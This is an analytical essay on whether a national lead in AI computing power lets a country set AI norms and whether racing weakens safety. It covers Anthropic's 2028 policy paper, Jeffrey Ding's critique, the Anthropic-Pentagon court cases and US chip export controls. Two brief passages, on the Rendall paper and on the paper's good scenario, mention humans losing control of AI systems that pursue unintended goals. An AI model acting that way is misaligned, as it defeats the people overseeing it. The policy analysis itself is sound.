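# Computing power, national rivalry and the rules for advanced AI

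## The two claims and what would count as evidence for them

Companies build AI models such as ChatGPT by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and they need more of the same chips to run the finished models for users. Policy writers call this processing power compute. Most of it sits in large data centres. American firms design most of the advanced chips, and since 2022 the US government has used export controls (limits on selling chips, chipmaking machines or related services to other countries) to keep the best chips out of China.

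Two claims about compute recur in the policy debate. The first is that the country with the most compute will set the rules and norms for AI. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has argued a version of this in a policy paper about 2028. The second is that competing for that position pushes developers and governments to deploy risky systems too soon.

Both claims matter more if one expects frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, to have large effects. Many people in the debate expect them to become transformative AI, meaning AI that can change the economy, science and the balance of power as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To people who expect this, a few months' lead and a few extra months of testing both look very valuable.

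### From compute to norms

The first claim has a think-tank version and a government version. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan (2025) argued that the nation that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have "critical leverage over the rules and norms governing its use". Read strictly, this claim covers only the use of compute, but in the report's conclusion Egan extends it to the norms that govern AI as a whole, which is much harder to show. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published the same month, puts it most bluntly: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". An ecosystem includes models, software and customers as well as chips, so a finding that chips alone decide little would not refute the government's version.

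The claim is that more compute produces more capable models, that other countries then adopt those models and the hardware they run on, and that adoption spreads the supplier's norms to those countries.

Egan bases the link between compute and capability on scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably with the amount of calculation used to train it. Developers also use compute to run experiments and to let a finished model work longer on a question. They use their best models to help build the next ones, so Egan expects an advantage to reinforce itself. At the extreme, this process becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with less and less human work.

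The compute gap is the ratio between the computing power available to two countries' developers, while the lead is the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. Egan cites an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months. Suppose a follower has one-eighth of the leader's compute. With better methods alone, it needs three halvings, or 24 months, to match the leader's present model. If its own compute also doubles every six months, roughly the pace at which Egan reports training runs growing, the wait falls to about ten months. This arithmetic is crude and leaves out talent and data, among other things, but it suggests that the lead grows much more slowly than the gap. To double the lead under these assumptions, the leader would have to go from eight times the follower's compute to sixty-four times.

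Followers also have shortcuts. They can use distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or remote access, which is renting chips in a data centre in another country. Because of remote access, a count of the chips inside China understates what Chinese developers can use. Egan notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance, and that many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how. Egan replies that following is always cheaper than going first, so R1 fits the known trends. That seems right, and it also means that a large compute gap can coexist with a short lead.

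Adoption abroad is the middle link in the chain, and Egan's argument about it is mostly about physical infrastructure. A customer can switch models fairly easily, but a country that has paid for data centres and power plants will not soon replace them. The White House therefore wants to export the "full AI technology stack", from hardware to standards, to every country willing to join an American alliance. Yet Egan, writing about China's programme of digital infrastructure abroad, also observes that governments accept inferior technology when the better kind costs too much or is too complicated to obtain. If so, the most capable supplier will not necessarily win the customer. Open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run or change them, weaken the connection further, because a user can adopt the model without using the supplier's chips or signing its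 terms. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the plan by the think tank's staff, Caleb Withers judged that Chinese open-weight models were already ahead of American ones in both capability and use.

The last step depends on what a norm is, and the word covers four different things:

- Laws. A speed limit is one, and so is a statute that obliges AI developers to report serious incidents.
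- Technical standards, the shared specifications that let products from different makers fit together or reach the same level of security. The everyday case is the shape of a charging plug.
- Developers' safety practices. A carmaker may run crash tests that no law demands; an AI developer may check before release whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.
- The built-in behaviour of models. A car that chimes until the driver fastens the seat belt has a norm built into it. So does a chatbot that avoids the subject of Tiananmen Square, and Egan points to censorship of this kind in DeepSeek-R1.

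A supplier probably has much more influence over some of the four than others. Built-in behaviour travels with the model, at least until someone retrains it. Egan expects safety practices to spread similarly. If allies adopt American models and the practices that come with them, he argues, those practices will become de facto standards, whatever any committee decides. A supplier can also write conditions into its contracts, such as security requirements or limits on use. It has less influence over laws, since a country can buy American chips and still regulate what runs on them.

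Egan's historical examples are weaker support than they look. In 2012 the United States used its influence over SWIFT, the messaging network for international bank payments, to disconnect Iranian banks, and Egan notes that observers widely credit this with bringing Iran to the nuclear deal of 2015. A dominant provider did extract a concession in that case, but from one country, on one issue, by cutting it off. In another example, China restricted imports of Norwegian salmon after the Nobel committee in Oslo gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, and Norway's share of China's salmon market fell from about 90 percent to under 30 percent by 2013. China's leverage came from the size of its market as a buyer, and a country or bloc can have that kind of power with very little compute.

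Drexel (2026) wants the United States to win, but raises the sharpest doubts about this last step. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes three ways rivalry might shape AI's values: one country becomes so dominant that its values spread by themselves, countries deliberately build values into the products they export, or rivals negotiate shared controls. Only the first follows from a technical lead alone, and Drexel thinks it is the least likely, partly because Chinese developers are only months behind. His main counter-example is the internet, which American engineers designed to resist central control but China turned into an instrument of surveillance and censorship.

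### From a close rival to harm

The second claim, in its simplest form, is that people cut corners when they are afraid of losing. Racing means giving up caution for speed because a rival might get there first. On this account, a rival close behind or just ahead creates time pressure, which leads developers to test less or governments to weaken their rules, and systems that nobody has properly checked then do more harm.

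In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the case at the level of states. They warn that a race between the United States and China to build AI far more capable than people could end with the rival winning, with a war, or with humans losing control of systems that pursue goals nobody meant to give them. Losing to the rival is a risk of competition but has nothing to do with haste. War could break out even if every system worked as designed, for example because one side feared a sudden shift in power and struck first. The second claim applies most directly to loss of control, since they expect striving to be first to set off a race to the bottom in safety practices and their regulation.

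They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but that belief in such a race has taken hold in the United States. So the chain can start if decision-makers think a rival is close and racing, even if it is neither.

The rival can also be domestic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics to include AI developers as well as "state-like actors". One respondent blamed these dynamics for more lobbying against regulation. Another thought that companies could make the race less intense fairly easily, because none of them wants an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident and the public backlash that would follow. That respondent was less sure about competition between countries.

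Some behavioural evidence supports the early part of the chain. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced against an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. Appetite for risk alone did not explain the pattern. But the game made unsafe development faster by design. It cannot show whether a real developer would gain useful time by dropping a test, or whether the developer's managers would accept that trade.

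*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the general argument that each competitor can act sensibly, given what it expects of the others, and all of them can still end up less safe than they would like. It adds that legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all favour safety, so anyone who says that competition has reduced safety has to show it for the setting in question. This seems the right standard, and it is stricter than the one applied in much of the advocacy for this view.

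### Why both claims can be true

The two claims are compatible, though people often present them as opposing positions. Someone can think that the leading country will shape AI's norms and also that trying to become that country is reckless. Belief in the first claim is much of the reason countries compete for the lead. People who hold both claims have good reason to support pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

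One can also accept the second claim's logic and conclude that the United States should go faster. Drexel argued in *Promethean Rivalry*, an earlier report for CNAS, that China is an unwilling partner in diplomacy, so near-equal capabilities would probably trigger a race to the bottom in norms. Drexel's remedy is to extend the American advantage as far as possible.

The two camps agree that a close race is dangerous, but they disagree about whether trying to widen the lead would end it. The answer depends on whether the rival would respond by speeding up, whether a leader with time to spare would spend it on safety, and whether a large lead is possible at all. On the last point, Drexel's 2026 essay puts Chinese developers only months behind, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier advice. A national lead would also do nothing about competition between companies in the same country.

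### What to look for

Each link makes a prediction that events could bear out or contradict.

| Link | Would support it | Would weaken it | Cases that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to capability | The lead in models grows as the compute gap grows | The follower stays within a few months despite a large, lasting gap | US chip controls since 2022 |
| Capability to adoption abroad | Foreign customers choose the most capable models, and the hardware that goes with them | They choose weaker models that are cheaper, open or free of conditions | American chips and Chinese open models in other countries |
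| Adoption to norms | Customers take on a supplier's law, standard or practice that they would not otherwise have chosen | Customers take the technology and write their own rules, or suppliers follow rules made by a bloc with less compute | The same exports; the EU AI Act |
| Close rival to time pressure | Developers bring releases forward when a rival gains on them | Schedules stay the same whatever the rival does | Mathematical models of racing; release decisions |
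| Time pressure to less testing or weaker rules | Developers shorten or skip tests, or governments drop rules, because of a rival | Testing expands or new laws pass while competition tightens | Safety testing and regulation under competition; plans to slow development |
| Less testing or weaker rules to harm | Incidents occur that the missing test or rule would probably have prevented | Hastily released systems do no more damage than others | Release decisions and later incidents |

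The United States has the most compute, but it also has a huge market, many allies and the world's main reserve currency, so American influence over AI norms would not by itself show that compute was the cause. The informative cases are those where a government or bloc has a lot of compute but little influence, or the reverse. The European Union is perhaps the best single test of the first claim because it has a big market and comparatively little compute.

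The second claim is hard to test because developers' motives are hard to establish. A developer may release models faster because its tools have improved, and it may cite China when lobbying against a law it would have disliked anyway. Public statements about the race are therefore weak evidence of competitive pressure. It would be much stronger evidence if a developer cut short its planned tests after a rival's announcement.

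A scenario is a conditional story of how events could unfold. A good one shows how a link might work and what an early sign of it would be, but it is not an observation, even if it comes with a probability. People are most tempted to use scenarios in place of evidence for the final link, from haste to harm, because the harms that worry them most are rare or have never happened. A few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about that link, and we would have to trace the causes of a single accident carefully before blaming the race for it.

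## Anthropic's 2028 paper: the argument that a compute lead lets democracies set the rules

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, bases recommendations for the US government on the first claim. *2028* argues that the United States and its allies can use their advantage in compute to set the rules for AI if the US government acts soon. The paper came out during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip exports, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict.

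The paper often calls the competition a race, but it cautions that the word can wrongly suggest a finish line. It describes a continuing contest on four fronts: intelligence (who develops the most capable models), domestic adoption (who puts AI to the best use in business and government), global distribution (whose chips and models the world economy runs on) and resilience (who stays politically stable while AI upends the economy). It leaves the last of these aside. Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects capable models to win customers too, but it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply.

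The two scenarios are set in 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, with the lead growing. Most of the world runs on American AI, Chinese firms sell only to a small group of autocracies, and democracies have "breathing room" to set rules and norms. In the second, Washington has left the controls as they are or loosened them. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China deploys AI faster than the United States does. Chinese military hackers are deeper inside other countries' infrastructure, Huawei and Alibaba data centres offer cheap, adequate models across poorer countries, and authoritarian governments shape the norms.

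### The premises and their support

Anthropic does not number its premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. By about 2028 AI will be transformative. It will make mass repression cheaper and change the military balance. The paper has evidence that progress is fast, but the date is Anthropic's own forecast.
2. Compute is the most important ingredient of frontier AI. The paper supports this with the history of AI progress and with complaints from Chinese executives about a shortage of chips.
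3. Chinese developers keep up by smuggling chips, using remote access and distilling American models. The paper has good evidence that they do these things, and much less about how far it helps them.
4. If the United States closes those routes, it can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper gives no calculation behind the figure.
5. The political system whose developers build the most advanced AI first will shape the rules and norms for it. The paper asserts this.
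6. Democracies will use that influence to protect liberty, and authoritarian governments would use it for repression. The paper documents repression in China but only asserts the part about democracies.
7. A neck-and-neck race weakens safety, and talks with China go best when the American lead is large. The paper describes how a close race could do this, without an example. It asserts the part about talks.

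The paper ends with three requests. Anthropic asks the US government to act against smuggling, foreign data centres and gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines, and to spend more on enforcement. It wants Congress to make clear that distilling American models without permission is illegal, and it wants developers to be able to share information about such attacks with each other and the government. Finally, it asks the administration to keep promoting exports of American chips and models.

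The best-documented part of the case is how Chinese companies get around the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asia, which is legal because the controls cover sales but not rental. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. This evidence does not show how good Chinese models would be without such help. Anthropic also says Chinese models are close to American ones partly because Chinese researchers are talented, which its proposed policies would not change.

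Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months is plausible, but only if Chinese developers cannot copy what American ones have done. The paper cites a study estimating that tighter controls would leave the United States with about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. At the rate of progress in methods that Egan cites, a follower with one-eleventh of the leader's compute would need about 28 months to match the leader's present model, or about 12 if its own compute also doubled every six months. This calculation also assumes that new methods reach both sides equally. Anthropic argues that they will not, because finding better methods takes compute for experiments, and that would lengthen the lead.

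The paper's evidence that racing reduces safety is weaker than it looks. Anthropic predicts that in a close race, companies on both sides would release models with fewer precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It then cites figures showing that Chinese developers publish fewer safety tests than American ones and that their models refuse fewer dangerous requests. These figures compare the two groups but do not show that either became less careful because the other was catching up. Anthropic estimates that American models were only "at least several months" ahead in May 2026, so if a close rival has this effect, American companies should already show some sign of it. The paper gives no example of this at Anthropic or any other company.

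The claim about talks is that a United States far ahead would have more leverage, because it could offer Beijing more and threaten it with more. That may be right, but a government far behind might also suspect that any agreement would keep it in second place, and the leader would have less reason to accept limits on itself. The paper does not discuss any past negotiation that could help settle which effect is stronger.

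### From American models to rules that protect liberty

The paper's argument about chips supports a political conclusion, but the step to that conclusion is the least defended part. It assumes that being first brings the power to set rules, and that a democracy will use that power to protect liberty. The first assumption at least has proposed mechanisms behind it, such as Egan's point that countries do not soon replace data centres they have paid for. The paper offers little support for the second beyond the contrast with China.

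The paper describes how Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. The more fundamental danger it describes is that AI could end rulers' dependence on the large numbers of people they have always needed to carry out surveillance and repression. But AI would end that dependence for any government, including a democratic one. People in a democracy would then be protected by the law, the courts and someone's willingness to refuse. Anthropic was already testing all three against the US government by the time the paper appeared.

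The dispute was with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had since March 2025 been using Claude models made for national security. The terms had always prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person in control. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the models.

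In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

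The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman says in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he calls illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. So the dispute was mainly about who sets the limits on military use. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals case, objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" and wants officials answerable to voters to set the terms of war. This serious argument is awkward for Anthropic, whose paper says that democratically elected governments should be responsible for AI's rules. The reply is that a limit to lawful uses protects people only as far as the law has kept up. The civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT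 (2026) supported Anthropic in court with a brief about how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust the company. The district court contrasted this claim with the fact that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic right after the ban and were still discussing work on its newer model, Mythos.

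On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, ruling two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned a 2018 law against supply-chain risks, which covers people who sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority opinion, by Judge Katsas, held that manipulating a product requires no bad motive. (CCIA, a trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.) A supplier that trains its model and enforces limits on its use can therefore count as a risk, even if it does so openly. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had acted on the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.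 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law for saboteurs and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

The two courts interpreted different statutes, and the appeals court did not dispute Judge Lin's conclusions about the statute before her. They disagreed more directly about why the government had acted. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the petition by then, and the exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force going into December 2026.

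This dispute counts against the simple version of Anthropic's premise. The company built a frontier model in a democracy and asked for two limits that protect liberty, but the elected government refused both and tried to drive it out of federal work. Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. A large customer was thus imposing its norm on suppliers, the reverse of what the first claim predicts. But Anthropic also defied the government in public, sued it and won in one court, and a judge in the other court took its side. It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer doing the same to the People's Liberation Army. The dispute therefore supports a weaker premise, that democracies give people ways to contest how the state uses AI.

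The weaker premise does not support Anthropic's conclusion. Neither court had to decide what the government may do with AI surveillance. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so even if Anthropic wins every appeal, officials can buy a model from a company that sets no such limits. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many to choose from. A dependable limit would have to come from Congress, but the paper's three requests do not include one. The omission is odd because Amodei had called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" in a January essay.

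### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, criticized the paper about two weeks after it appeared. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he focuses on what happens after someone builds a powerful model, a stage that Anthropic assumes moves fast. The paper says that a government can field a new military capability "in weeks, not years".

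Ding replies that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, have never worked that way. In his research on more than ten of them, the effects on economies and armies were slow to arrive. Electrification changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, whereas Anthropic focuses on drone swarms. He also traces the "weeks" to a discussion of weapons development in the war in Ukraine, and thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in drones there. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of one or two years matters much less, and the long-run drawbacks of export controls matter more. The controls could push China to develop its own advanced chips and lead suppliers to build supply chains that future controls cannot reach.

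Ding also objects that China is worse at adopting technology than Anthropic assumes. The second scenario depends on China putting slightly weaker models to better use than the United States does. China has strong cloud-computing companies, but Ding reports that its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. China is also well behind on his measure of cooperation between the military and civilian industry. He is arguing from earlier technologies, and AI may be easier to adopt than cloud computing was, but he offers more evidence than the paper gives for the opposite view.

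Ding also rejects the choice between two futures. He thinks it repeats the mistake many people made when they expected the internet to spread democracy by itself. In his view, Chinese technology is unlikely to make a government authoritarian unless it was already inclined that way. Countries also don't pick a complete American or Chinese package. The American company Perplexity has offered its subscribers a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, and before that a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to remove the censorship. The DeepSeek case challenges the expectation that norms spread with products, whichever country they come from, because Perplexity adopted the model without the norm built into it.

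Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would improve safety. He cites a formal model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors can make a race either more or less dangerous, depending on the conditions. He also points out that tighter chip controls will make cooperation with China harder, including any scheme that uses chips to verify an agreement. He says the controls might still be worthwhile, but Anthropic should acknowledge this drawback. His remaining points are weaker. He answers the complaint about distillation partly by recalling that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of book piracy, which is irrelevant to whether distillation helps China. He also grants that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might give the state early access to a model like Mythos Preview, which finds such flaws by itself, although he thinks the rules are ambiguous.

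The obvious reply to Ding is that AI may not behave like electricity. If recursive self-improvement takes off, AI's capabilities could grow far faster than those of any earlier technology, and AI could also do much of the work of adoption. Electric motors did not design better motors or reorganise the factories that used them. A reader made this reply in a comment under the newsletter, complaining that Ding gives the possibility a single sentence.

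Ding concedes that self-improvement could make AI different, but he points to an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job had to become designing the environment in which the AI agents worked and checking the results. If a team of three at a leading AI company needed such adjustments, an army or an economy will need far more, and Ding expects that to take time.

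Both sides are probably right about different uses. A small, skilled group can exploit some capabilities, such as finding software flaws, without waiting for anyone else to change. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Government hackers could presumably move as fast, so a year's lead might matter a great deal in hacking. Reorganising logistics, hospitals or an officer corps is much more like electrification, so the pattern Ding describes should hold for longer there. Mass surveillance falls in between. A single agency can run it but must first collect and connect the data, and China has already done a good deal of that. Self-improvement would weaken Ding's argument most where few people need to cooperate.

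Fast self-improvement would also make the least-defended part of Anthropic's argument more important. If the leader's systems improve that quickly, a lead of months becomes a huge difference in power, so limits on how the leading government and companies use that power matter more.

### What the two scenarios leave out

The paper gives no numerical probabilities. It says that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible", and that there is a "high likelihood" of looking back on 2026 as the breakaway opportunity for American AI. A reader judging the policies would want to know how much they change the odds. Tighter controls that raise the chance of a large lead from 10 to 80 percent would justify much greater drawbacks than controls that raise it from 50 to 60 percent, and the paper's wording is consistent with either.

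The scenarios also change the policy and the outcome together, so two of the four basic combinations are missing.

| | American lead of 12–24 months | China a few months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Washington tightens controls | Scenario one | Missing: talent, better methods or Chinese chips make up for the lost supply |
| Washington does not | Missing: China falls behind anyway, for lack of chips and money | Scenario two |

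Both missing cases are plausible. Anthropic writes that Chinese developers lack the domestic compute to compete, and the revenue and capital to pay for it, so they might fall behind even if Washington did nothing new. Each box also contains mixed outcomes. American models could be far ahead while most poorer countries run cheap Chinese ones, or American technology could spread everywhere while each country writes its own laws for it.

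In the good scenario, no US government uses the best models for surveillance at home, no company becomes too powerful for the state to control, and no American system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Yet Rendall and colleagues count losing control of AI among the main dangers of a race, and it can happen to the side that is winning. American developers in the scenario keep releasing much stronger models and extending their lead rather than using it to improve safety. Since China gets similar capabilities in 2029 or 2030, the lead postpones automated repression there by a year or two, and Anthropic does not explain what would stop it after that.

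## US chip controls since 2022: how far a lead in compute became a lead in models

In Anthropic's good scenario, tighter chip controls help give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. The country has had chip controls since October 2022, and Chinese chipmakers still produce only a small fraction of the computing power that American ones do. Yet until late 2026 Chinese models stayed within months of the best American ones, and the American lead showed no clear sign of growing.

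### What each rule restricted

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. In October 2022 it banned exports to China of any AI chip as capable as the A100, which Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had released in 2020. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), describes the aim as hindering China's ability to develop and run AI at scale. The United States and its allies also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips. McGuire credits those restrictions with holding SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at a level of technology that Nvidia last used in 2020.

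The 2022 rule defined forbidden chips by their performance, so Nvidia designed weaker ones for China that stayed under the limits. BIS extended the ban to these in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with an even weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside a chip's processor and feeds it data, to the controls.

None of these rules covered renting computing power. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore legally use thousands of them in Malaysia. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chip exports, but four months later the Trump administration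 announced that it would not enforce the rule.

In November 2025 the Trump administration refused to let Nvidia sell China a version of Blackwell, its newest generation of chips, as Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) recounts. In December it approved sales to China of the H200, an older chip with more than six times the H20's processing power. Under rules from January 2026, Chinese customers could buy up to half as many H200s as American customers did. That could have meant two million chips, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. McGuire warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own industry could supply before 2028 or 2029.

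Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. US approval was not the main obstacle, since a House committee counted nearly 900,000 approved sales of AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters story listed by CFR. The Chinese government was urging companies to use Chinese chips, and it withheld permission for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) in *Jensen Huang is back*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chip to China. Chinese developers therefore got advanced American chips mainly by smuggling and renting, even in the year when the US government was most willing to allow sales.

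On 16 November 2026, BIS extended its controls to rented computing power. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the existing controls through data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, compared with the tens of thousands used in a frontier training run.

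The threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among them. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the customer is American.

Some routes remain open. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Smuggling was already illegal, so the rule affects it mainly by requiring extra licences for countries that smugglers have used. Chip controls do not restrict access to American models, which distillation requires, although Anthropic notes that a developer also needs a certain amount of compute to distil well.

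### Megaspeed

It can be hard to tell a rental business from a smuggling operation. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips in South-East Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. According to Grunewald, this was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. But when Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found only about 86,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

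Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that US officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and that Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. The investigation became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied to sell more chips to China, admitted to an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom the US government suspects of spying for China. Singapore is investigating her over possible false declarations about server purchases, and says its case is unrelated to espionage. Huang left his post within days, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. The rule on remote access came out between his departure and his reinstatement, though Wiley's lawyers call it "long-awaited".

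According to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026), the Justice Department charged a Chinese executive on 8 December with financing servers for Megaspeed and helping to ship them to China. The defendant is a fugitive, so a trial may be a long way off. The department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

### Estimating the compute gap

To estimate a compute gap, analysts multiply each side's number of chips by the performance per chip and, ideally, by the share of that performance actually used. They often express the result in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated the first two factors for the 2026 output of Nvidia and of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The usage shares below are made up to show how the third factor affects the result.

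| | Chips made in 2026 | Performance per chip (H100 = 1) | Output on paper | Share in use (made up) | Output in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 0.88 million | 30% | 0.26 million |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million | 40% | 9.2 million |

Nvidia makes about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei on paper, and 35 times as much with these shares. Epoch AI does not quantify the difference in use, but it expects Huawei's chips to perform worse in practice than on paper because the company's software is less mature.

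McGuire had used the same method in December 2025 and estimated that Huawei's output would be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire favours the controls, but these figures, which Anthropic cites, come from a case that is deliberately generous to Huawei. It assumes Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. His middle case has Huawei below 3 percent in 2026 and at 1 percent in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei makes more chips every year, because Nvidia's production is also growing and its chips are improving faster than Huawei's.

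Memory is Huawei's main constraint for now. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of processor dies a year for Huawei if they made nothing else, but the dies are of little use without memory. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's chips in 2026 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, its output might stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei has had foreign help with processors too. McGuire reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly made nearly three million dies for it in 2023 and 2024.

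The ratio between two companies can be very different from the ratio between their countries. Nvidia sells to the whole world, other American companies also design AI chips, and Chinese developers use many American chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total computing power from the supply of chips, and a companion article, *A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated it from what China's models need. Both arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100 equivalents.

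Both estimates are uncertain, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The demand-side analysis found a minimum of about 558,000 H100 equivalents and reached 2.8 million by assuming that only 20 percent of the total is in use. If the real share were 40 percent, the total would be 1.4 million. The supply-side article claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. Still, if 2.8 million is about right, Nvidia's output in 2026 alone is roughly eight times China's entire stock.

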